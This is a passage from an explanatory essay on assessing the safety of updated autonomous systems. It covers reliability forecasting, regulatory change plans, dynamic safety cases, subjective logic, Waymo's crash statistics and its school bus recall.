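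All these results assume that neither version has failed. Salako and colleagues warn that after a company fixes a fault in the old version that killed somebody, a fresh assessment may be too optimistic if it ignores what the fault revealed about the original assumptions. They also call it unethical and dangerous to choose a form of belief because it gives the best figure.

### Forecasting from the trend

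A company might instead argue from its whole history of updates. If failures have become rarer with each release, the trend may continue. Software reliability growth models forecast the trend by fitting a curve to the distances between failures and extending it. They assume that each failure exposes a fault and that engineers try to fix it, so the distances tend to grow.

The forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve. Suppose the rate at which safety drivers take over from a test fleet falls from one per 1,000 miles to one per 2,000 over the first million miles. In the Goel-Okumoto model, which suits software with a fixed number of faults that each cause failures equally often, the rate halves again with every further million miles, reaching about one takeover per million miles after 10 million. In the Musa-Okumoto model, each repair reduces the rate by less than the one before, and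 the forecast at 10 million miles is one takeover per 11,000. The forecasts differ by a factor of more than 90, but the early data can hardly show which model is right, because both give the same rates at the start and end of the first million miles and similar ones in between. The first model resembles a world with ten types of surprise, and the second a world with a very large number of rare ones.

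Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, therefore trusted no model in advance. They applied eight models to 51 months of Waymo's reports to California, which contained 528 takeovers, known as disengagements. After each disengagement, they used every model to forecast the distance to the next one, then compared the forecasts with what happened. Most of the models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. Correcting each model's later forecasts for its past errors removed much of the disagreement between models, and the more accurate models put the median distance to the next disengagement at about 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

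That is useful for planning a test programme, but it is weak evidence about safety, partly because disengagements depend on the safety driver as well as the car. Zhao and colleagues note that as the software improves, drivers may trust it more and pay less attention, so they may fail to take over when they should. These missed takeovers also lower the disengagement count.

A more basic problem is that the assessor has to decide about the latest update, which may make the system worse even if the overall trend is falling. If the latest release made fatal crashes ten times as likely, a forecast based on earlier releases would stay just as favourable until the next death. Checking past forecasts can't remove this risk, because a model may be accurate for twenty releases and wrong about the twenty-first. Zhao and colleagues see a more modest use for these models, as a source of the prior belief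 for a CBI calculation. Predictions made with 99% confidence would then have to be right about 99% of the time, and researchers have rarely checked calibration at such high levels.

Distrust of reliability forecasts extends beyond driverless cars. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that offers no guidance on predicting reliability from development measures such as the defect detection rate, because the available methods did not give results "in which confidence can be placed".

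### Agreeing on changes in advance

If every retraining of software that reads medical scans required a new application, manufacturers would update rarely and leave known errors in place. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore reviews a predetermined change control plan together with the device, and changes covered by the authorised plan don't need a new application. Congress gave the agency explicit authority for such plans in 2022, and the FDA finalised guidance on them for AI-enabled software in December 2024.

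A plan has three parts. The manufacturer first describes the specific changes it intends to make, such as retraining a stroke detector on images from new scanners. A modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain and test the model, and release each new version, with criteria that the version must meet. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the protocol. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new submission.

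The acceptance criteria matter most. Suppose the stroke detector finds 95% of strokes, and the protocol accepts any new version that scores no more than one percentage point below its predecessor. Five successive updates could each pass and together reduce the detection rate to 90%. Comparing every version with the one the FDA originally reviewed would prevent this. The test set also has to be large enough. With 1,000 scans of strokes, chance alone moves the measured rate by about 0.7 points, so a real loss of one point could go unnoticed.

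The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, contains a similar rule. A high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation do not count. The rule would not apply directly to the taxi, because the Act leaves the requirements for road vehicles largely to vehicle approval law.

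Under an FDA plan, somebody tests each new version before patients depend on it, but a car that learned in the field would change its own weights while driving, and nobody would have tested the result. Current vehicle safety standards do not recommend this, and it would also leave much less evidence about each version. If the hypothetical fleet had 2,000 cars and each learned separately, there would soon be 2,000 different versions on the road. Each would drive about 6,000 miles in six weeks. If a car had no failures in that time, its record would support an upper limit of one failure per 2,000 miles, compared with one per 4 million miles if the whole fleet shared the same software. An assessor could combine the cars' records only with a strong argument that the learning process never made any of them worse. Zhao and colleagues suggest that restricting how the software learns might one day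 support such an argument, but they describe it as "yet to be invented, perhaps infeasible".

A change plan for robotaxis would be more feasible. It could specify in advance which components the company may retrain, which test sets each release must pass, how long the release must run silently, and how many cars may receive it in the first week. If the company followed the same plan every time and kept the results, assessors would have a growing record of how often releases that passed these tests later turned out to be worse than the versions they replaced, and could base φ on that record. The plan would not prove that any particular release was an improvement.

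## Keeping the safety argument up to date

A change plan governs how a company tests its next release, but the company also has to keep its safety case accurate. A safety case can become wrong even if nobody edits it. Suppose a company argues in its safety case that a taxi stuck on a railway crossing will get help in time because remote operators answer a taxi's call within ten seconds. If the fleet doubles and the number of operators doesn't, an answer may take half a minute.

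In a dynamic safety case, claims like this one are linked to live measurements. When answering times rise, the claim about ten seconds fails, and so does the argument about railway crossings, but the argument about braking distances still holds. Denney, Pai and Habli proposed the idea in 2015, according to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, by Benjamin Herd and three colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems.

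A computer can update a numerical measure of confidence in a system much more often than people can revise the written safety argument. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, studied an unmanned aircraft that taxis along a runway using a neural network and a camera on its wing. In a flight simulator, they calculated moment by moment the probability that the aircraft was within 2 metres of the centreline. Their model divides the runway into nine strips and updates the probability that the aircraft is in each one, using the latest image, the network's estimates and the aircraft's earlier position. A falling probability of being near the centreline can trigger an intervention while the aircraft is still moving. But Asaadi and colleagues think people should revise the written argument between missions, because its main purpose is to convince other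 people.

The model Asaadi and colleagues chose also shows a weakness of using a single probability. When the input is unlike the data they used to build it, the model spreads the probability evenly over all nine strips. Seven of these lie within 2 metres of the centreline, so the calculated probability that the aircraft is within 2 metres is 7/9, or 78%, although this figure contains no information about where the aircraft is. The model could also give 78% for an aircraft in plain view that was drifting towards the edge, and an operator might want to respond differently in the two cases.

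### Safety performance indicators

The safety performance indicators (SPIs) that Koopman and Wagner rely on come from UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products. Herd and colleagues quote the standard's definition of SPIs as "metrics supported by evidence that use threshold comparisons". If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim it is attached to counts as violated.

An ordinary performance metric, often called a key performance indicator, need not be tied to a safety claim. A taxi company will want to know its average pickup time and its detector's overall accuracy. But if accuracy falls from 99.1% to 98.9%, an assessor can't tell what that means for safety unless a claim in the safety case depends on it.

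UL 4600 separates lagging SPIs, which record failures after they have happened, from leading ones, which give earlier warning. Crashes, system failures and interventions by human drivers are lagging indicators, and the number of low-confidence classifications is a leading one. For a taxi, a few SPIs might look like this:

| Claim | Violation | Type |
|---|---|---|
| **The taxi stays stopped for a school bus that is letting children off** | Any taxi drives past one | Lagging |
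| **The detector works in heavy rain** | More than 1% of detections in heavy rain have a score below 0.6 | Leading |
| **Remote operators answer in time** | More than 5% of calls wait longer than ten seconds | Leading |

The first of these could have revealed Waymo's problem with school buses, but only if something detected the violations. If the taxi drove on because its network had misread the bus's stop sign, a monitor that relied on the same network would not record a violation.

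Ratiu and others have therefore proposed "meta-SPIs", which monitor the indicators themselves. For example, a company could count the violations that its own monitors missed but outsiders reported. Some indicators also change much more slowly than others. A company can measure detection errors every second, but it might check only once a year whether its test data still represent the city. Herd and colleagues suggest giving the result of such a check less weight as it ages.

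### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Subjective logic is a way of calculating with opinions that keeps a lack of evidence separate from evidence against a claim. An opinion divides a total of one into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. After r successes and s failures,

b = r/(r + s + W)

d = s/(r + s + W)

u = W/(r + s + W)

The prior weight W determines how quickly uncertainty shrinks as evidence accumulates. Researchers usually set it to 2 for a yes-or-no question. To get a single estimate, they add a fraction of the uncertainty u to the belief b. That fraction is the base rate a, usually one half, so the estimate is b + au.

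Herd and colleagues apply this to a neural network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before deployment, it detected 2,334 cones and missed 106:

| Evidence | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No tests** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **10 cones, all detected** | 0.833 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.917 |
| **2,334 cones detected, 106 missed** | 0.956 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.956 |

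Each opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible detection rate is. For the cones, the curve has a narrow peak near 95.6%. With the usual values of W and a, the method starts from a uniform prior and gives the same estimate as ordinary Bayesian updating.

Herd and colleagues attach a belief of 0.956 to a claim about the detector's performance. This number is roughly the share of cones that the detector found, not the probability that the claim is true. That probability depends on the detection rate that the claim requires. On the Beta distribution, the probability that the detector finds at least 95% of cones is about 93%, and the probability that it finds at least 97% is less than 0.1%. The belief would be 0.956 for either requirement.

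### Doubts about the tests

Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) compare the test result with a stated target. In their example, a learned function passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, or 99.5%, against a target of 98%. With so many tests, chance alone would rarely move this estimate by even a tenth of a percentage point. But some labels may be wrong, and the tests may not represent real use. Allowing for these doubts lowers the estimate to 98.76%. The estimate is still above the target, but its lower bound is now below it, so the tests no longer show with enough confidence that the function meets its requirement.

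A small doubt can have this effect under trust discounting, an operation that Herd and Burton (2024) use in *Can you trust your ML metrics?* to combine a test result with an opinion about how far to trust the test. It multiplies belief and disbelief by the degree of trust and adds the remainder to uncertainty. Suppose an assessor has 99.25% trust in the labels and 99.25% trust that the tests are representative, for a combined trust of about 98.5%. Belief falls from 0.995 to 0.980, and uncertainty rises from 0.00005 to 0.015. With a base rate of one half, the estimate is 0.980 + 0.0075, or about 98.76%.

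About 130 tests would give an uncertainty of 0.015. A doubt of 1.5% has therefore made 40,000 tests no more informative than 130 perfect ones, and the 95% lower bound falls to about 97%. This may be too harsh, because trust discounting treats doubtful tests as if they contained no information. The base rate also matters more than before. With a base rate of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the estimate would be 99.4%, and the tests provide no evidence about which base rate is right.

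Engineers can allow for some of these doubts without subjective logic. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) cautiously assumes that every labelling error hides a dangerous failure, and adds the labelling error rate to the failure rate. In its example, where one label in 1,000 is wrong, the number of misses the developer can accept in the test falls from 149 to about 64. The developer can estimate the labelling error rate by having people relabel a sample. Estimating how well the tests represent next winter's streets is much harder, with or without subjective logic.

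Both methods show that a raw test score is usually too favourable. In Herd and Burton's example, a network that recognises traffic signs found 98% of them. Fraunhofer reports a conservative estimate of 96%, or about 95% after also allowing for the calibration of the network's scores.

### Updating during operation

Herd and colleagues also extend the method to a car in use. In a driving simulator, their monitor processes ten frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. The monitor computes an opinion from the ten frames and combines it with the existing opinion in two steps.

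The first step, cumulative fusion, adds the new successes and failures to the old ones. The second moves some of the belief directly to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief d′ in the latest ten frames. If the share moved is exactly d′, then

new belief = b(1 − d′)

new disbelief = d + bd′

and uncertainty stays the same. Without a violation, d′ is zero and the second step does nothing.

Suppose the cone detector starts with its test result of 0.956. Ten clean frames raise the belief by about 0.0002. Ten frames with one violation make d′ equal to 1/12, and the belief falls to 0.876. It would then take about 4,400 clean frames to recover, or a little over seven minutes at ten frames a second. Ordinary Bayesian updating would have lowered the estimate by only about 0.0002 after the violation. (In the paper, the changes are larger and faster, because Herd and colleagues add some uncertainty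 to the initial opinion to allow for doubts about the test data.)

In one simulated scene, the detector got several cones wrong, probably because some of them hid others. Belief in the claim dropped and then slowly recovered, but both belief and uncertainty ended lower than they started. In another run, which had no violations, belief rose steadily. A short drive at night left considerable uncertainty because the monitor had collected too little evidence. The rule behaved as its designers intended in these runs, but the paper doesn't compare the resulting levels of confidence with how often the claim turned out to be true, so we can't tell whether those levels were right.

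The monitor's definition of success is also lenient. It counts a frame as a success even if the detector misses four cones out of ten, or if the frame has no cones in it. Driving along a road without cones would therefore raise confidence in the cone detector. The simulator supplies the true position of every cone, which a real car doesn't have. A company could partly make up for this by checking its recordings, since a cone that the car detects at 10 metres was presumably also there when the car was 40 metres away.

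Herd and colleagues depart from Bayesian updating so that a violation has an immediate effect, but their result is no longer the probability that follows from the evidence. It depends on the order of events. Belief ends at 0.956 if the violation comes before 4,400 clean frames and at 0.902 if it comes after them, whereas Bayesian updating gives about 0.984 in either order. The penalty also depends on the length of the window, because one bad frame in a window of 100 lowers belief much less than one in a window of ten.

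Over a long period, the rule can make belief unreasonably low. Suppose one frame in every 1,000 is a violation. Each violation moves a twelfth of the accumulated positive evidence to the negative side, so the positive evidence stops growing at about 11,000 frames' worth, while the total keeps growing. After 100,000 frames, or just under three hours, belief is about 0.11, even though the detector has met its threshold in 99.9% of frames. Such a collapse might be reasonable for a claim that something never happens, but not for a claim about a detection rate. Giving old evidence less weight would reduce the problem, but Herd and colleagues leave the details to future work.

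The rule therefore works better as an alarm than as a measure of confidence. A company could use it to decide when to slow its cars or call in an engineer, and keep a separate Bayesian estimate for the assessor. In 2024 Denney and Pai described a dynamic safety case that uses ordinary Bayesian updating and then uses the revised probabilities to update the risk of the whole system. Herd and colleagues consider the two approaches complementary. They also suggest acting only when a drop in confidence persists, and giving regulators periodic summaries instead of a live feed.

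### Recording and answering objections

Specific observations, as well as counts, can give reasons for doubt. A reviewer might notice that the test images of cones came from the same roadworks as the training images. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls this an undercutting defeater. The detector may be as good as the company claims, but the test is weak evidence of that. A recording of a taxi driving into a cone is a rebutting defeater, because it is evidence that the claim is false. New tests at other roadworks could answer the first objection, but the company would have to change the car or the claim to answer the second.

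Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) makes a systematic search for defeaters, or reasons the argument might be wrong, part of building a safety case. The search has to be deliberate because people who have written an argument tend to notice the evidence that supports it. Reviewers can also write a counter-case, an argument for the opposite conclusion. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes a form of Assurance 2.0 that software can check. It includes "side claims", which state why a step in the argument is justified, so a reviewer can challenge the step directly. In the stopping argument, for example, a side claim might be that braking tests on a dry track apply to worn city streets.

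If the reviewers find that the objection holds up, the affected part of the argument becomes "unsupported" under the procedure in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which adapts Assurance 2.0 to advanced AI models. The claims that depend on that part then need other support. If the objection fails, the reviewers can keep it in the safety case with their answer. Keeping this record is useful after an update, because an answer such as "the training set contained no images from these roadworks" may no longer be true of the new version.

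Objections that reviewers can neither confirm nor dismiss remain as residual doubts. They may concern the quality of the evidence, a step in the reasoning that might not hold in actual use, or surroundings that the developer can't control. For example, a taxi company can't establish beforehand whether pedestrians will learn to step out in front of its cars. It can record the doubt, explain why it considers the risk acceptable for now, and measure how often people step out. Accepting such doubts one at a time can be risky, because thirty minor doubts may together amount to a serious one.

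Defeaters can also help a company choose its SPIs. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, whose work Herd and colleagues summarise, ask what could happen in operation to challenge each claim in a safety case. For each challenge, they identify the evidence that would reveal it and the reading that should trigger a response. The company then chooses what to monitor based on the weak points of its argument, rather than on what its cars already record.

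Waymo's published accounts describe a less formal procedure. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company reviews readiness before deploying its cars, then monitors whether they meet the metrics on which the approval was based. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes Waymo's later framework as "layered, credible, and dynamic". The layers cover the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the running of the service, and each has its own hazards and acceptance criteria. Waymo checks credibility through a Case Credibility Assessment, which examines whether the claims, arguments and evidence are reasonable and trustworthy. The framework is dynamic because Waymo treats safety first as a property that emerges during development, then as an acceptable prediction at approval, and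 finally as confidence that grows with use.

In such a framework, the school bus violations would be evidence against both a behavioural claim and the prediction Waymo made when it approved the release. A good record of the objection would state which claim had failed, why earlier tests had missed the problem, and what would now count as an answer. The violations that Austin's school district reported after Waymo's reassurance in November show why the record should define an answer. A company that closes the objection as soon as it releases a fix may do so too early. It would be safer to wait until the updated cars had met enough stopped buses without passing one.

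### Whether confidence in an argument can be a number

Aviation gives a practical reason to measure confidence. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and requires independence for 33 of them. For software two levels less critical, it sets 62 objectives and requires independence for 8. Rushby (2017) points out that if meeting all 71 makes a case convincing, meeting fewer must make it less convincing, and engineers need some idea of how much less.

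Researchers have proposed many ways of calculating confidence in a safety argument. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined 12 of them for NASA and found little evidence that any would give trustworthy results when used by working safety engineers. Most of the inventors had not tested their methods in experiments or against historical cases, and had offered only an example in which the calculation gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway gave counterexamples in which the calculations produced implausible answers.

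Suppose a method averages the confidence in ten claims, each about a different hazard. Nine have 99% confidence, and the developer has no evidence for the tenth, that the taxi brakes for pedestrians. The average is still about 89%. Another method, which Herd and Burton describe, counts the defeaters that reviewers have eliminated. If they have eliminated three out of five, confidence is 3/5, which the method's inventors warn is not the same as 60%. A developer could raise it to 98/100 by listing and eliminating 95 trivial defeaters, even though the two serious ones remained.

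Dempster's rule, which several of the methods use to combine opinions, has a well-known counterexample. Suppose two engineers investigate why a taxi stopped late. One is 99% sure that the camera failed, the other is 99% sure that the laser scanner did, and each gives the remaining 1% to the brakes. The rule multiplies their figures for each cause and rescales the results to add up to one. Each engineer gave zero to the other's preferred explanation, so only the brakes are left, and the result is complete certainty that the brakes failed. Herd and Burton cite Audun Jøsang, who developed subjective logic, as replying that the rule is correct for some situations and that people have applied it to the wrong ones. Subjective logic therefore offers different rules for different situations, but an engineer can still choose the wrong one and get a result that looks just as precise.

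Practitioners seem to share some of these worries. In interviews, people who had worked on real safety cases said they relied mainly on peer review, defeaters and checklists. They preferred qualitative methods. Their concerns about numerical methods included the extra work and the difficulty of interpreting the results.

Some researchers who quantify confidence have since narrowed their claims. *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a set of slides by Rushby on Assurance 2.0, applies probabilities only to arguments that reviewers have already judged to be sound. The doubt about the main claim is then at most the sum of the doubts about each piece of evidence. Twenty pieces of evidence with a 1% doubt each would leave a doubt of up to 20%, whether or not the doubts are independent. Summing avoids the problem with averages because a claim with no evidence has a doubt of 100%, which good evidence elsewhere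 can't offset. Assessors use the total to find the weak parts of an argument and to compare arguments, not to decide whether to approve the system.

The restriction to sound arguments leaves out much of the difficulty in an open world, where the main worry is often that the argument omits a hazard. The sum contains no term for a claim that nobody thought to make. But if assessors refuse to put a number on the argument, they can't use some methods that reduce the amount of driving required. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* combines testing with a prior probability that the system contains no critical faults, and that probability has to come from the safety case. Conservative Bayesian inference needs a similar starting figure.

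Graydon and Holloway mainly challenged the lack of testing, which dynamic safety cases could help to address. A company could record its confidence in each claim at launch and check a year later which claims its SPIs had contradicted. If 20 of 100 claims held with 95% confidence turned out to be false, its method would clearly be setting confidence too high. This check would work for claims about detection rates and answering times, but it would be of little use for claims that deaths are extremely rare, because a year of driving might contradict none of them even if several were false.

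### AssuranceOps

Revising a safety case by hand takes time, and if a company releases new software every six weeks, the document will soon describe a version that is no longer on the road. DNV's *AssuranceOps* proposes building the revisions into MLOps, the automated pipelines that many companies already use to train, release and monitor their models. These pipelines can detect a drop in a model's performance, but they don't usually record which safety claim depends on that performance.

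DNV's example is an autonomous ship that uses a vision model to detect obstacles. The safety case includes the claim that the ship can navigate safely in fog, partly because the vision model works in reduced visibility. When engineers retrain the model, or monitoring shows that a camera has degraded, the pipeline would send the new evidence to that claim and trigger a review of whether it still holds, what the engineers need to test again and which evidence they can reuse. The pipeline would also have to produce any new evidence the safety case requires, such as evidence about a port with unfamiliar buoys, before the release.

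This would probably catch outdated evidence sooner than an annual review. But DNV sells assurance services and wrote the recommended practice on which AssuranceOps is based, and its article reports no trial results. One promised benefit is that a company can avoid costly recertification by reassessing only the modules that a change affects. But retraining can change a network's behaviour in other conditions, so engineers who retrained the ship's vision model on images of fog would still have to repeat its night-time tests.

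## What the robotaxi record shows

Waymo's taxis have now driven far enough to test some of these methods on real data. On its safety page, Waymo compares the crashes in their 271.3 million driverless miles, up to the end of June 2026, with those of human drivers in the same areas, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
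|---|---|---|---|
| **Any reported injury** | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| **Airbag deployed in any vehicle** | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| **Serious injury or death** | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo's researchers developed the method in peer-reviewed papers. In the latest, which covers the first 56.7 million driverless miles, they found 79% fewer injury crashes, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

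The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in a preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers started from the crash reports that companies have had to file with NHTSA since 2021, many of which describe trivial contacts, such as a scraped undercarriage. They merged 1,692 records into 977 incidents and kept only the 736 that were crashes on public roads with the automation driving. They then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on it.

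They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved driverless Waymo taxis. Those taxis drove about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, so they had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The taxis' rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

The IIHS team is independent of Waymo, but it relied on Waymo's mileage figures and on crash descriptions that the companies wrote and often partly redacted. Its result is therefore a better check on Waymo's method than on Waymo's data.

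### How the human benchmark moves the result

Researchers have to estimate the human crash rate because drivers don't report every scraped bumper and nobody records which streets they drive on. The choices researchers make in that estimate can change the result a great deal.

Both teams excluded freeways from the human data. Waymo used data from the counties where it operates and gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most. Teoh and colleagues used whole urban areas, so their San Francisco figure includes Oakland and other places the taxis did not serve. They estimate that human drivers in San Francisco have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Waymo estimates 6.71.

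Under-reporting explains part of this gap. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate by about 47%. Without that adjustment, the two benchmarks are nearly equal in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but Waymo's is still 3.6 times as high in San Francisco. Much of the remaining difference is probably because the city's streets are busier than those in its suburbs.

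Waymo's figures allow a rough test of how much these choices matter. Its taxis had about 182 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles. The number to expect from human drivers over the same distance depends on the benchmark:

| Benchmark | Injury crashes expected | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| **Waymo's own** | 1,024 | 82% |
| **No adjustment for unreported crashes** | 696 | 74% |
| **IIHS rate for San Francisco, adjusted for unreported crashes** | 625 | 71% |
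| **IIHS rate for San Francisco, no adjustment anywhere** | 425 | 57% |

The taxis do much better than human drivers even by the 57% figure, which is deliberately unfavorable to them. It counts every alleged injury in a taxi's crash but only the human drivers' injury crashes that were reported to police, and it treats San Francisco's densest streets as average for the region.

Teoh and colleagues dealt with under-reporting by discarding minor taxi crashes instead of adding unreported human ones, so their result depends on which crashes they discarded. If they counted all 372 crashes of driverless Waymo taxis in their sample, the taxis' crash rate would be 83% higher than the human rate. If they counted only the 25 that they felt sure a reasonable person would report, it would be 88% lower. Counting crashes in which an airbag deployed requires less judgment. Waymo doesn't adjust the human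 figures for under-reporting of these crashes, and its taxis' rate is still 82% lower.

Both comparisons count crashes regardless of fault, which matters because a taxi that brakes for no reason may cause a crash for which the driver behind is blamed. Teoh and colleagues judged that the taxi was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes. Police-reported crashes in the United States involve about 1.8 vehicles on average. If exactly one driver were mainly to blame for each, then counting only the crashes for which each group was mainly to blame would put the taxis about 91% below human drivers. But that figure would depend heavily on how the company described each crash.

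Comparisons with human drivers can also confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. When two human drivers collide, the police record one crash, but two vehicles have crashed. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, involving 3.3 vehicles. A taxi fleet's rate counts crashed taxis, so it should be compared with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make the taxis look about 1.7 times as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as they are.

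Some of the injury reduction comes from taxis being empty. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 taxis had nobody inside. Of the crashes involving empty taxis, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% for occupied ones. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the taxi, so the similar reduction in airbag crashes suggests that empty taxis explain only a small part of the injury reduction.

The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, as well as old cars. An assessor could reasonably ask for a comparison with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. An insurance study that Waymo cites did make a separate comparison with newer cars. Over 25 million miles, the taxis had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

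### Which claims the mileage supports

The evidence of a reduction is strong for injuries of any severity, for airbag deployments and for serious injuries, although the count of serious injuries is small. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. If that benchmark is right, a count of three is consistent, allowing for chance, with a reduction of anywhere from 85% to 99%.

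The evidence for single cities and crash types is often much weaker. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.9 over the same distance, so a fleet that was just as safe would have a 15% chance of having none. The IIHS study found a crash rate 3% above the human rate in Austin, based on two crashes. For cyclists, it found three crashes, with a confidence interval from 62% below the human rate to 3.7 times that rate. Waymo's larger dataset has nine crashes that injured a cyclist, against 65 expected for human drivers, which is enough to show a reduction if the benchmark is sound.

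The study covers too few miles to show whether Waymo taxis are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. (The national figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is lower, partly because the IIHS rate includes every vehicle in a fatal crash.) No Waymo taxi was involved in a fatal crash during the study's 50 million miles, but a fleet with the human rate would have had a 33% chance of the same result.

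At the human rate, about six fatal crashes would be expected over 271.3 million miles. Waymo does not report deaths separately, and it considers the mileage too low to show a statistically significant difference. If all three of its most serious crashes were fatal, a fleet with the human rate would have a 15% chance of having three or fewer fatal crashes. If none were fatal, a fleet with the human rate would have only about a 0.25% chance of matching that, and the 95% upper confidence limit on Waymo's rate would be about half the human rate. Even then, the miles come from many software versions, and the latest might be more dangerous than the average.

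Deaths may have fallen by more or less than injuries, because the reduction varies widely by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but front-to-rear ones fell by only 48%. There were 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, compared with 13 expected, a difference that could easily be chance. The effect on deaths depends on which types of crash kill people and on whether the taxis prevent the worst crashes of each type. Waymo has also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging but depend on how faithful the simulations are.

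An average over the whole record also hides recent changes. The reduction in injury crashes was 82% in Waymo's update at 170 million miles, and still 82% at 220 million miles (Waymo 2026, to the end of March) and at 271 million. But if the injury crash rate had doubled in the three months to June, the overall reduction would have fallen only to about 79%. A company that wanted early warning of a bad release would need to look at each period separately, and accept much less certainty about each one.

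### School buses

Crash averages also miss dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anybody. In the autumn of 2025, for example, Waymo's taxis drove past stopped school buses. In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo attributed this to its software release of 20 August. The software already had a feature that moved a taxi out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and it then sometimes classified a taxi waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, so the taxi moved off.

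Waymo therefore attributes the behaviour to the August release. The new prediction method may well have been better on average, and testing it alone might have shown an improvement. The danger came from combining it with an older, unchanged feature.

Waymo noticed the problem fairly quickly. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the company's monitoring recorded the first known event on 22 September, three days before the first citation. Engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to send out a repair without waiting for the next scheduled release, and every affected taxi had it by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. By then, police or school authorities had issued 12 citations. Waymo decided on a formal recall only on 2 December, after the repair was complete, so the date of a software recall is a poor guide to when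 the danger began or ended.

Waymo's confidence in the repair proved premature. When it announced the recall, it said that its fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service in school districts, despite a request from Texas authorities, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the Austin school district had already reported another violation on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*.

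An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty taxi was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A remote agent in Michigan answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

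In January a remote agent overrode a correct decision to stop, as the prediction software had done in the autumn, so repairing that software could not have prevented the incident. Waymo could keep a taxi stopped while its cameras detect an extended stop arm, whatever the remote agent answers. But this would help only if the software recognised the arm reliably, and the taxi presumably requested help because it had not. The claim that a taxi stays stopped for a school bus therefore needs evidence about the agents' training, their view of the scene and their error rate, as well as about the software.

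In 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the reported incidents occurred after Waymo had completed the repair, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The repair therefore did not end the problem, but it may still have helped. The later incidents came from a longer period than the roughly two months before the repair, and schools were also watching more closely by then. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA also wants to establish what caused the later incidents.

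Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. A count of the stopped school buses its taxis have met would be more informative, because a citation requires a camera or a witness, and taxis meet few school buses during the summer holidays. By the failure-free formula, about 900 consecutive encounters without a violation would support an upper limit of one violation per 300 encounters at 95% confidence.

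### Emergency scenes, floods and power cuts

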